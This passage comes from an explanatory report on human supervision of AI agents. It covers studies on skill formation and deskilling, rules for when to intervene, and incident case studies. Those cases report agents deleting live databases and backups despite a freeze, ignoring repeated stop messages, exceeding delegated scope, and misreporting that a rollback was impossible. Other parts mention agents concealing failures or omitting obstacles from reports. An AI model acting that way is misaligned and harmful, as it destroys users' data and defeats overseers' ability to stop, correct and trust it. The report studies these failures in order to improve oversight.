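But a session can succeed on these measures and still contain a mistake that nobody noticed, such as one the agent repeated in its own tests. Experts may be most useful for catching such errors, and the study would not show it. The ratings may also exaggerate the effect of expertise. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice. And because Anthropic compared sessions instead of following individuals over time, the study can't show whether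 using agents increases or reduces their users' expertise.

### Learning with an AI's help

A randomised experiment gives better evidence about how people acquire the knowledge that supervisors need. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. All had used Python at least weekly for a year or more, and most were junior. Each developer completed two coding tasks, either with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

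Developers who had used the assistant scored 17% lower than those who had not, and did not finish significantly faster. An unofficial summary, *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, gives average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. If those figures are right, the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unassisted group's score. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer from the unassisted group would outscore one from the assisted group about seven times in ten. With 52 people, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

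Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, and those who understood less to begin with may have delegated more. The Decoder suggests that the unassisted group may have scored higher overall because they ran into more errors specific to the library, which apparently helped them understand it. People supervising an agent that fixes its own errors before anyone sees them would miss that kind of practice.

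The experiment used an assistant that helped on request, not an agent working alone, and tested people soon after a short task. Agents may harm learning more because they take over more of the work, but this is an extrapolation. Other experiments on AI and learning have found conflicting overall effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42.

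In both cases, the outcome depended on how people used the AI. In the first experiment, people learned more when they asked for explanations, and in the trials, the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants again chose how to use the AI, so the comparison remains uncertain, but it fits Shen and Tamkin's results. A developer who asks an agent why it chose a fix probably learns more than one who only approves it.

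### Losing a skill already learned

People who are already skilled have more skill to lose. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The doctor still does the examination, so this is at most a parallel to supervising an agent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres, published by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

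A fall of six percentage points is medically important and would rarely occur by chance alone. But nobody assigned procedures at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, especially if doctors started using AI for certain kinds of patient and examined the others without it.

A more recent trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

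| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors had not improved with the AI, so perhaps they had barely relied on it and had little to unlearn. The inexperienced doctors did improve while they had it. They also seemed to do better after it was removed than before it was introduced, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure. Some of these doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase.

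The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth after AI exposure were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the figure was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Both results are consistent with a moderate loss of skill, or with a loss that occurs only where doctors come to depend on the software. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable concern, but these studies can't be used to estimate how much a developer will forget while supervising an agent.

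### Could poor supervision make agents worse?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these concerns in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage could spread from supervisors to the agents. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove. A tired or detached supervisor approves quickly, especially if the agent's explanation reads well. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make it harder for the next supervisor to pay attention.

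This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval and approval no longer tracks whether the action was right. In the invented example, more than 99% of the skimming developer's approvals would be right, but she would approve nine in ten of the harmful requests, so nearly all the feedback on harmful actions would be wrong.

Separate studies support parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite some in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and others in which agents concealed their failures. No study they cite follows the whole loop from inattentive approvals to a worse model. GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to leave known obstacles out of its reports would fit the theory, but many other features of its training could explain it.

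The loop should also be stronger the more developers train on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards training on feedback from AI systems, which they think further weakens human feedback as a corrective. But the shift should also weaken the loop, since careless approvals would influence the model less. To test the theory, a developer could train one model on ordinary approvals and another on approvals that a second person had carefully checked, then see which model's mistakes people miss more often.

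### Remedies, and which ones researchers have tested

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies but report no experiment of their own. Several of the remedies draw on earlier research, mostly on people doing work other than supervising agents.

| Remedy | What the shop could do | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Have the developer write down what a script should change before she sees the agent's version | With people using AI advice or AI writing tools |
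| Planted errors | Slip in a fake harmful request and see whether she refuses it | In airport baggage screening, as a measure of performance |
| Rotation | Alternate between supervising an agent and doing the same work by hand | With older automation, in a flight simulation |
| Practice without AI | Have her fix some bugs alone every week | Mainly argument so far |

On friction, Mitchell and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that making people think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. But users may dislike such designs, and the shop's developer, who already skims to save an hour, might well try to bypass them. Friction therefore makes most sense for the few actions that would be hard to undo.

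Some of the most relevant evidence concerns rotation between supervising a task and doing it by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated task in a flight simulation while doing other work. After doing the automated task by hand for ten minutes, they caught more of the automation's failures. This suggests that manual practice can restore attention as well as preserve skill, though the experiment lasted a few sessions rather than months.

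Planted errors could show whether a supervisor is still catching mistakes, which ordinary approval logs can't, and could make harmful requests common enough to be worth looking for. If the shop added four fakes a day, the developer would face about one harmful request in 40 instead of one in 200. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The shop could reduce this problem by telling the developer that it plants errors and, afterward, which ones they were. It would also have to ensure that a fake request does nothing if she approves it. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

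In 1983, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, which is close to practice without AI, and using simulators where that was impossible. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Practice without AI would slow a software shop's work on some bugs, and no trial has yet measured how much of it a developer would need to stay able to spot an agent's mistakes.

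### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that these effects are modest and temporary because people may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a web page. They also cite users' own accounts of struggling to pay attention, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their last argument is that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

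The evidence about users is weak. The personal accounts include blog and Reddit posts, whose writers may not be typical, and writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. The argument about speed is stronger, because what a developer learns about one model's weaknesses may not hold for the next. But in Anthropic's data, experienced users interrupt their agents more often, which could mean they have learned when to step in.

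How supervisors adapt depends largely on the feedback they get. Someone who clicks on a poor search result usually finds out within seconds. If the developer approves a script that changes the wrong addresses, she may hear about it weeks later, or a colleague may fix it without telling her. Her feedback comes mostly from harmless requests that she didn't need to read, so she adapts by skimming. She would be more likely to adapt in a useful way if the shop told her about every harmful action she had approved.

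## When should a person step in, and when should the agent be left to recover?

A supervisor who can't read everything has to choose which problems to deal with. She can leave some alone, because agents often fix their own errors through later reasoning and actions, without outside help. Researchers call this self-recovery. If the online shop's developer steps in whenever her agent goes wrong, she will spend much of her time on errors it was about to fix, but if she always waits, some errors will do damage she could have prevented.

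### How often agents repair their own errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 traces of agents using desktop programs and websites for *When to Intervene?* and found 1,403 errors in them. Two language models labelled the errors separately, and three researchers checked every label. In one trace, an agent searching for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the search form. It noticed the mistake on the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

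Agents resolved 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Noticing an error usually took about one step, while correcting it took longer and varied more.

The gap between desktop and web tasks may come mostly from differences in the model and the traces rather than the tasks. GPT-5 produced all the web traces and did none of the desktop tasks. The web traces also contained no screenshots, so some recoveries may not appear in them.

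Comparing models on the same tasks is more informative. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of them, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. Sonnet 4.5 also made fewer errors. Across all the desktop traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left about 1.05 errors unresolved per trace and Sonnet 4.5 about 0.35. This supports the claim that better models need less help, since the newer model left about a third as many errors for a person to fix. But the data include only errors that reviewers could see in the trace. If agents rarely repair the errors that nobody notices, the true recovery rates are lower.

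### Why recovery and success go together

Among the 727 traces with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they resolved every error, 18.0% of those where they resolved some, and 20.6% of those where they resolved none. This correlation does not show that letting agents recover leads to success. An easy task makes an agent more likely both to fix its errors and to finish, and an agent that runs out of steps leaves its error unresolved and its task unfinished. The group with some errors resolved probably contains harder tasks, because each of its traces must have at least two errors, while the other groups include traces with just one.

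Duan and colleagues did not intervene in any of these runs, so their data can't show whether help would have rescued the agents that failed or slowed down the ones that recovered.

They also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. If so, a supervisor who steps in early deprives the agent of a useful lesson. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that recovers from one of these will probably recover from the next, even if it learned nothing from the first.

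### A rule for stepping in

Whether to step in depends on four quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the error will persist if nobody helps
- *L*, the loss that help would avoid if it does persist
- *C*, the cost of the supervisor's attention
- *D*, the damage from interrupting an agent that would have recovered.

Stepping in avoids a loss of *qL* on average. It always costs *C*, and with probability 1 − *q* it also does damage *D*. It is worthwhile if *qL* > *C* + (1 − *q*)*D*, which rearranges to

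*q* > (*C* + *D*) / (*L* + *D*).

Suppose an unresolved error wastes ten minutes of the shop's time, helping takes the developer two minutes, and a needless interruption wastes one more. She should then step in if the chance that the error will persist is above (2 + 1) / (10 + 1), or 27%.

Sonnet 4.5 left 34% of its errors in desktop tasks unresolved. That is above the threshold, so a developer who knew nothing else about an error should step in every time. She could do better if she knew which errors would persist. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that makes this judgment from the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. For Sonnet 4.5, 72% of the errors it flagged did persist (its precision), and it flagged 64% of all the errors that persisted (its recall). For every 1,000 errors, of which 341 persist, this gives:

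| | Error would persist | Agent would recover |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor flags it, developer steps in | 219 | 85 needless interventions |
| Predictor doesn't flag it, developer waits | 122 missed | 574 |

With the figures above, always stepping in saves 751 minutes per 1,000 errors compared with never stepping in. Following the predictor saves about 1,500, and a perfect predictor would save 2,728. So in this case, even a mediocre predictor would save about twice as much time as always stepping in.

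The ranking changes once an unresolved error wastes more than about 16 minutes. Always stepping in then beats the predictor, because the time lost to the 122 missed errors outweighs the time saved. Duan and colleagues tuned their predictor to do about equally well on both kinds of error. A shop should instead tune it to the harm each kind does in its own work, so that it flags more errors when a miss does more harm. These counts are rough, because the reported percentages imply that the test included only 63 errors by Sonnet 4.5, and precision varied widely when the researchers repeated the training.

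### What an interruption does to an agent

Two experiments suggest that interrupting an agent can do a lot of damage, whereas the example assumes it does little. Software did the interrupting in both experiments, so they are better evidence of how agents react to interruptions than of how well people help.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail. The predictor was accurate, rating an example from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, undoing actions reduced one agent model's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's unchanged at 70%. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, which led the agent to abandon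 a correct answer it was about to give.

They show that intervention helps when *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *p* is the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* is the share of those failing runs that intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of successful runs that it spoils. This is the rule above for the case where intervening takes none of a person's attention. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled 56% of successful ones, which puts the threshold for *p* at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so intervention was expected to help slightly. In the full test, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

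In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of runs that started from exactly the same point, one with an intervention and one without, a comparison missing from Duan and colleagues' data. The intervention made the agent look at its surroundings again. Among 106 household tasks in which the agent had received outdated information, looking again rescued 17 runs and spoiled 10. When the information had been correct, it rescued 2 and spoiled 6.

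In a smaller set of tasks, simply asking the agent to rethink its plan lowered its success rate by 15 percentage points when its information was correct. A supervisor who asks "are you sure?" without adding anything new may therefore do harm. When the agent looked again only if a predictor expected this to help, its success rate rose from 70.3% to 73.3%. This rescued 11 of the 300 runs and spoiled 2.

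Vasudev and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently better at coping with interruptions, and the one that fell from 64% to 38% was itself large. The content of the interruption may matter more than the size of the model. The standard warnings in their experiment didn't include what was wrong. A developer who writes "the newest address is in the last column" gives the agent information it can use, so she should do less damage and rescue more runs, but she has to find the error first.

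### Waiting, and when it is too late

The developer can also wait two steps after an error before deciding whether to step in. By then, the agent has repaired about half of the errors it will eventually repair. Of 1,000 Sonnet 4.5 errors, about 670 would remain, and each would have a 51% chance of persisting, up from 34%. If she then stepped in on all of them, she would save about 1,740 minutes, more than she would save by following the predictor.

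This assumes that she can see at a glance whether the agent has recovered, and that two more steps do no harm. If waiting loses her more than about three minutes for each error that persists, stepping in at once is better.

If the agent's next action is irreversible, the developer can't wait to see whether it recovers. Suppose the agent has confused two address columns and is about to email several hundred invoices. Once it sends them, the developer can no longer prevent the loss, so waiting has the same result as never stepping in. It doesn't help if the agent would have noticed its mistake two steps later. In the rule, *q* becomes the chance that the error is still there when the agent acts, which is higher than the chance that it never gets fixed.

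The loss is also larger. If clearing up the invoices would take 300 minutes, the threshold falls from 27% to 1%. If the agent has already paused for approval, interrupting it does almost no damage, and the threshold is *C* / *L*, or about 0.7%. The shop therefore has a reason to require approval before the agent sends invoices and to leave it alone when it edits a local file.

### When errors come in clusters

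The rule so far treats each error separately. But one error can lead to others, so a mistake may be a reason to watch the agent more closely for a while. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies when a supervisor should take over a project and when she should hand it back.

They model incidents with a Hawkes process, which was first used for other events that come in bursts, such as earthquakes. In its simplest form, the rate of new incidents at time *t* is

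λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ₖ),

where μ is the baseline rate, *t*ₖ is the time of each past incident, and φ is the extra risk it adds, which fades as time passes. Their model has two types of incident, false claims about the project and invalid actions, and each type can make both types more likely.

Suppose the shop's agent normally has a 2% chance of an incident per hour. Each incident adds eight percentage points, and this extra risk halves every hour. If the developer takes over after an incident and will hand back control once the risk falls to 4%, she has to wait two hours. A second incident one hour in would raise the risk to 14%, and she would have to wait about two and a half hours from then.

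Yan and colleagues tested whether earlier incidents predict later ones by comparing models with and without incident history on two sets of records. On 78 coding sessions set aside for testing, which contained 52 incidents, the model with history gave the observed timings about 21% more probability per incident, on average, than the model without it. History also improved predictions on 950 runs of agents facing conflicting goals.

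Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. Their incident labels were provisional, and they had tried other versions of the model before the larger test. Incidents may also cluster because some sessions are harder than others, even if no error causes the next. This matters to a supervisor because careful checking can stop one error from leading to another but can't make a hard task easier.

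They then trained a policy in a simulation where a person could work with AI assistance or let the AI work alone. The policy chose how much to check and how urgently to switch between the two modes, weighing project quality against the human work, risk and handovers involved. It moved towards human control after incidents, then checked less and handed control back more readily during quiet periods.

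When the AI started in charge, this policy closed about 93% of the gap between never taking over and an approximate optimum that used full information. When the person started in charge, it closed about 75% of the gap between never delegating and the optimum. The time the person spent in control depended heavily on how strongly incidents were assumed to trigger more incidents. When Yan and colleagues raised that strength from half the standard value to one and a half times it, the person's share of the time rose from 0.9% to 73.6% in runs that began with the AI in charge.

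The simulation assumes checking reduces knock-on incidents, so its results can't confirm that it does. It also assumes the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens. In practice, an hour without reported incidents may mean nothing went wrong or nobody noticed, which makes it a weaker reason to hand back control. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays in detection could make sustained supervision more valuable. Their model also leaves out emergency stops, because the policy sets how likely a switch is at each moment and can't force one immediately.

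### Attention as a budget

A developer who supervises ten agents can't treat the value of her attention as fixed. While she spends two minutes on one agent, another may need her, so *C* should include the value of the help she could have given elsewhere. If that raises *C* from two to four in the earlier example, the threshold for stepping in rises from 27% to 45%.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply, some of which is used by each request. Turan labelled 125 proposed actions by a coding agent and had a language model score their risk. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20%.

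| Reviews before reliability falls | Share of actions to send for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was less safe than reviewing about two thirds. Turan makes clear that this follows from the fatigue he assumed and is not a finding about real people. If the reviewer never tired, reviewing everything would be safest. The evidence that people tire in this way is weak, as the study of Swedish nurses showed.

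A real reviewer might still skim when most requests are harmless, but this would be unlikely with the actions in Turan's study, because he judged two thirds of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Nearly all of an ordinary agent's actions are harmless, so an organization could probably filter out a much larger share of requests than his results suggest.

How much attention an agent needs also depends on how well it signals when it may be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, probably because the second system's doubtful cases included more of its actual errors. A company with 1,000 tasks a day would have 96 fewer to review each day if it chose the second system.

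*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turns the idea into a rule. An organisation limits each person's reviews to the number they can sustain at each level of risk. If the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The shop would then run only as many agents as the developer could keep up with, so she would not have to read less as agents were added. The shop would also see how much agent time supervision takes up, because agents would sit idle whenever she fell behind.

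### When the agent asks for help

An agent that asks for help saves its supervisor from having to spot the problem. It has also stopped on its own, so answering it does little to disrupt its work. But its questions still take up the supervisor's attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that agents send their requests to a coordinating program, which decides whether to pass each one to a person.

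Another approach is to limit how many questions an agent may ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested this with eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, where simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question used one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. The limit did not apply to confirmations required by the task's rules, so an agent that had used up its questions still had to get them.

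| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score under these limits, but that figure overstates how well the limits worked, because agents earned most of the score without asking anything. The share of the benefit from asking that remained is a better measure, and it suggests that the first question is worth much more than the third. Simply telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%.

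Some models asked much more useful questions than others. On telephone-support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Better models can reduce the burden on supervisors by asking more useful questions. A company that preferred agents that asked more often would have chosen GPT-4.1, even though its questions helped less.

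Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers. This cut the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss in performance. But the check sometimes blocked questions the agent needed to ask. On the shopping tasks, it treated options listed on a product page as preferences the customer had stated.

Agents also asked too little. Each shopping task withheld about seven requirements, such as a size or a maximum price, and agents without any limit obtained only 31% of them. Real users might volunteer more than the simulated ones, or answer more vaguely, so the best limit for the shop could be quite different.

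Most of these questions were about information the agent could detect was missing. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. If the shop's agent wrongly treats the first address in the database as the newest, it will change the records and send the invoices without asking, no matter how many questions it is allowed.

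## What do real failures show about stopping agents and undoing what they did?

An agent that is confidently wrong gives no warning, so the person responsible has to find out what it did, stop it and undo the damage. To study how these efforts fail, Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 failure modes. An incident can belong to several modes. They class 453 of the incidents as low autonomy, meaning that a person was involved each time the system contributed. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while people delegated the work, approved proposals or watched.

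In the most common failure mode, with 261 incidents, an agent goes beyond what its user understood she had delegated. Four other modes concern what people could do after something went wrong.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) | 152 |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) | 60 |
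| Someone tried to stop the agent or bring in a person, and it didn't work | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) | 42 |
| The people affected could not undo the action or get a remedy | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) | 42 |

### Why these counts are not failure rates

The 22% of cases in which people lacked time to intervene is a share of reported failures, not of all the jobs people give to autonomous agents. The databases contain only failures that somebody reported, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without knowing how many jobs agents did in total. Wang and colleagues warn that severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news are probably over-represented. The 152 incidents in the first row are errors that people noticed late, and they exclude errors that nobody ever noticed, since those can't enter a database.

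The collection is incomplete even as a list of reported failures. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. That suggests about 230 missing incidents, or a quarter of all eligible ones, although all 23 fitted the existing modes. The databases are also incomplete. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six were in both. If the two databases collected incidents independently, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total, of which they hold 30.

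The contrast between 6 and 54 in the second row follows partly from the definitions, because someone who is involved at every step usually has a chance to prevent the next one. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from the later years of a collection that spans 2016 to 2026, so the comparison mixes the effects of autonomy with those of newer products. Many of the low-autonomy examples involve chatbots and voice assistants, which are not agents in the sense used here. The collection is therefore less useful for measuring how often failures happen than for showing how they happen, which individual cases show best.

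### Replit: a deleted database and bad advice about restoring it

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes. The agent ran destructive commands on the live database anyway, then reported that it had deleted the database without permission.

Lemkin could not stop the deletion because he learned of it only afterwards. His freeze was an instruction to the model that the software did not enforce. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked, though Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. The engineer Vanlightly considers it lucky that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice.

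Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, gave a better answer, saying that a rollback covers database changes as well as edits by the user and the agent. An agent's claim that data is gone therefore needs the same checking as its claim that a job is done. Because a rollback covers so much, it can also discard good work done since the point it restores.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. He also promised a refund and an investigation.

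### Amazon: a second approval that did not happen

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud service AWS, went down for about 13 hours in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, according to The Decoder. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro was using an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug, and went ahead without the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems.

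Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, in the form of a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon says the claim that this incident affected AWS is entirely false. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* includes both versions of the December outage, while Wang and colleagues present the version Amazon disputes as fact.

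The engineers knew Kiro was making changes because they had allowed it to. A second person should have had a chance to object beforehand, but according to Wang and colleagues, nobody had that chance. A two-person rule assumes that the person with access also makes the decision. Here the engineer had the access but the agent made the decision, so a rule meant to require two people's judgement may not have secured even one person's. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the earlier sign-off process had gaps.

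Amazon could undo the damage, but the service was down for 13 hours. Customers who relied on it could not see what the agent was doing or stop it. How long a reversal takes therefore matters more to them than whether the action is reversible.

### OpenClaw: stop messages that did not stop the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had come to trust the agent after it worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, and to do nothing until she told it to.

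Yue's real inbox was much larger than her test inbox. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that the larger inbox triggered compaction, the automatic summarising of a long conversation, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Her trust was reasonable for the test inbox, but that inbox was too small to reveal this failure.

Unlike Lemkin, Yue could watch the damage happen. Her messages appear in a screenshot that Willison also describes:

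- At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing.
- At 6:01, she told it not to do that.
- At 6:02, she told it to stop and do nothing.
- At 6:03, she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old email. She had to run to the computer it was on to end the process.

In a test version dated 24 February, OpenClaw (2026) changed how its software handles such messages. The software compares each message with a list of stop phrases and aborts the task if one matches, whatever the model would have done. The new version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and accepted exclamation marks after a phrase. The release notes do not mention Yue, but both phrases match her messages. Her 6:02 message is also on OpenClaw's current published list.

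This is an improvement because stopping the agent no longer depends on the model following instructions. But the phrase has to be the whole message. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the published list, so the software would presumably treat it as an ordinary message. Under OpenClaw's currently documented default setting, such a message can redirect the agent but does not abort a tool that is already running. Someone in a panic is unlikely to remember which wording works.

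It is unclear how much Yue lost. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. However, one command in the screenshot includes the word "trash", and people can usually restore emails from a trash folder for a while. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent in the tool Cursor was doing a routine job for the company PocketOS in staging, an environment for testing changes before they go live. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent used an access token for Railway, the service that stored the company's data. The token was meant for managing internet domains, but it also let its holder delete live data, which wasn't obvious. The agent deleted the live database and every backup of the storage volume in about nine seconds.

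Nobody could have stopped the agent in time, because even a person watching the trace would have had only nine seconds to read the command, understand what it would do and press a button. Nor could anyone restore the database from those backups, since the agent had deleted them too. Afterwards the agent admitted to having "violated every principle I was given". PocketOS learned from the admission what had happened, but it is weak evidence of why, because a language model composes such an explanation after the event and may not describe what led to the action.

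In a case from the collection similar to the loss of backups, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

### When people find out late

In all four main cases, someone knew about the problem fairly soon. Other errors spread before anyone noticed them. Lovable's agent, which builds websites and apps, wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users.

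The delay matters even more when data leaves an organisation. In another incident, an attacker used a request that looked like routine administration to get a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The firm's system logged the export only after the data had gone. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't make someone forget a leaked record or be sure that every copy is gone. Preventing a leak is therefore the only complete protection, and finding one early mainly gives customers time to protect themselves.

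Some actions also affect people who have no connection with the agent. While exploring a gym's booking system, one agent removed a member from a waiting list, then reported that it could not restore her place. Even if the gym puts her back, she may already have missed a class.

### What makes recovery possible

Stopping an agent helps only if someone notices the problem, reaches the control and gets it to take effect before the action finishes. Suppose the online shop's agent is sending 600 invoices to wrong addresses, one per second. If the developer notices after two minutes and her stop works at once, she prevents 480 of them from going out, but if her message waits until the current command finishes, all 600 are sent. Some products deliberately make messages wait. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a feature that holds follow-up requests until the agent finishes its current task, which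 is convenient for adding work but useless in an emergency.

A stop control should therefore work outside the conversation and be within the supervisor's reach, which for Yue meant on her phone. It can either end the agent's process or withdraw its access. Withdrawing access is often safer, because the process may have started others that keep running after it ends. Neither method can undo actions that have already taken effect outside the system. When an Australian telecommunications company's incident-management bot repeatedly sent out technicians by mistake, stopping the bot would not have brought back those already on the road.

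Stopping can also leave a job half done. If the developer halts the address script halfway, half the records may be in the new format and half in the old. Databases can prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect together or not at all. If the script runs as a single transaction, stopping it before the end returns every record to its earlier state.

Protection against an action that takes nine seconds has to be in place beforehand. A backup helps only if whatever destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. PocketOS's backups could have protected it against some faults, but not against an agent whose token could delete them. The shop should keep at least one copy in a separate account that no agent can change, and practise restoring it. It should also make copies often enough to limit what a deletion would lose. With a nightly backup, a deletion the next evening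 would still lose nearly a day's orders.

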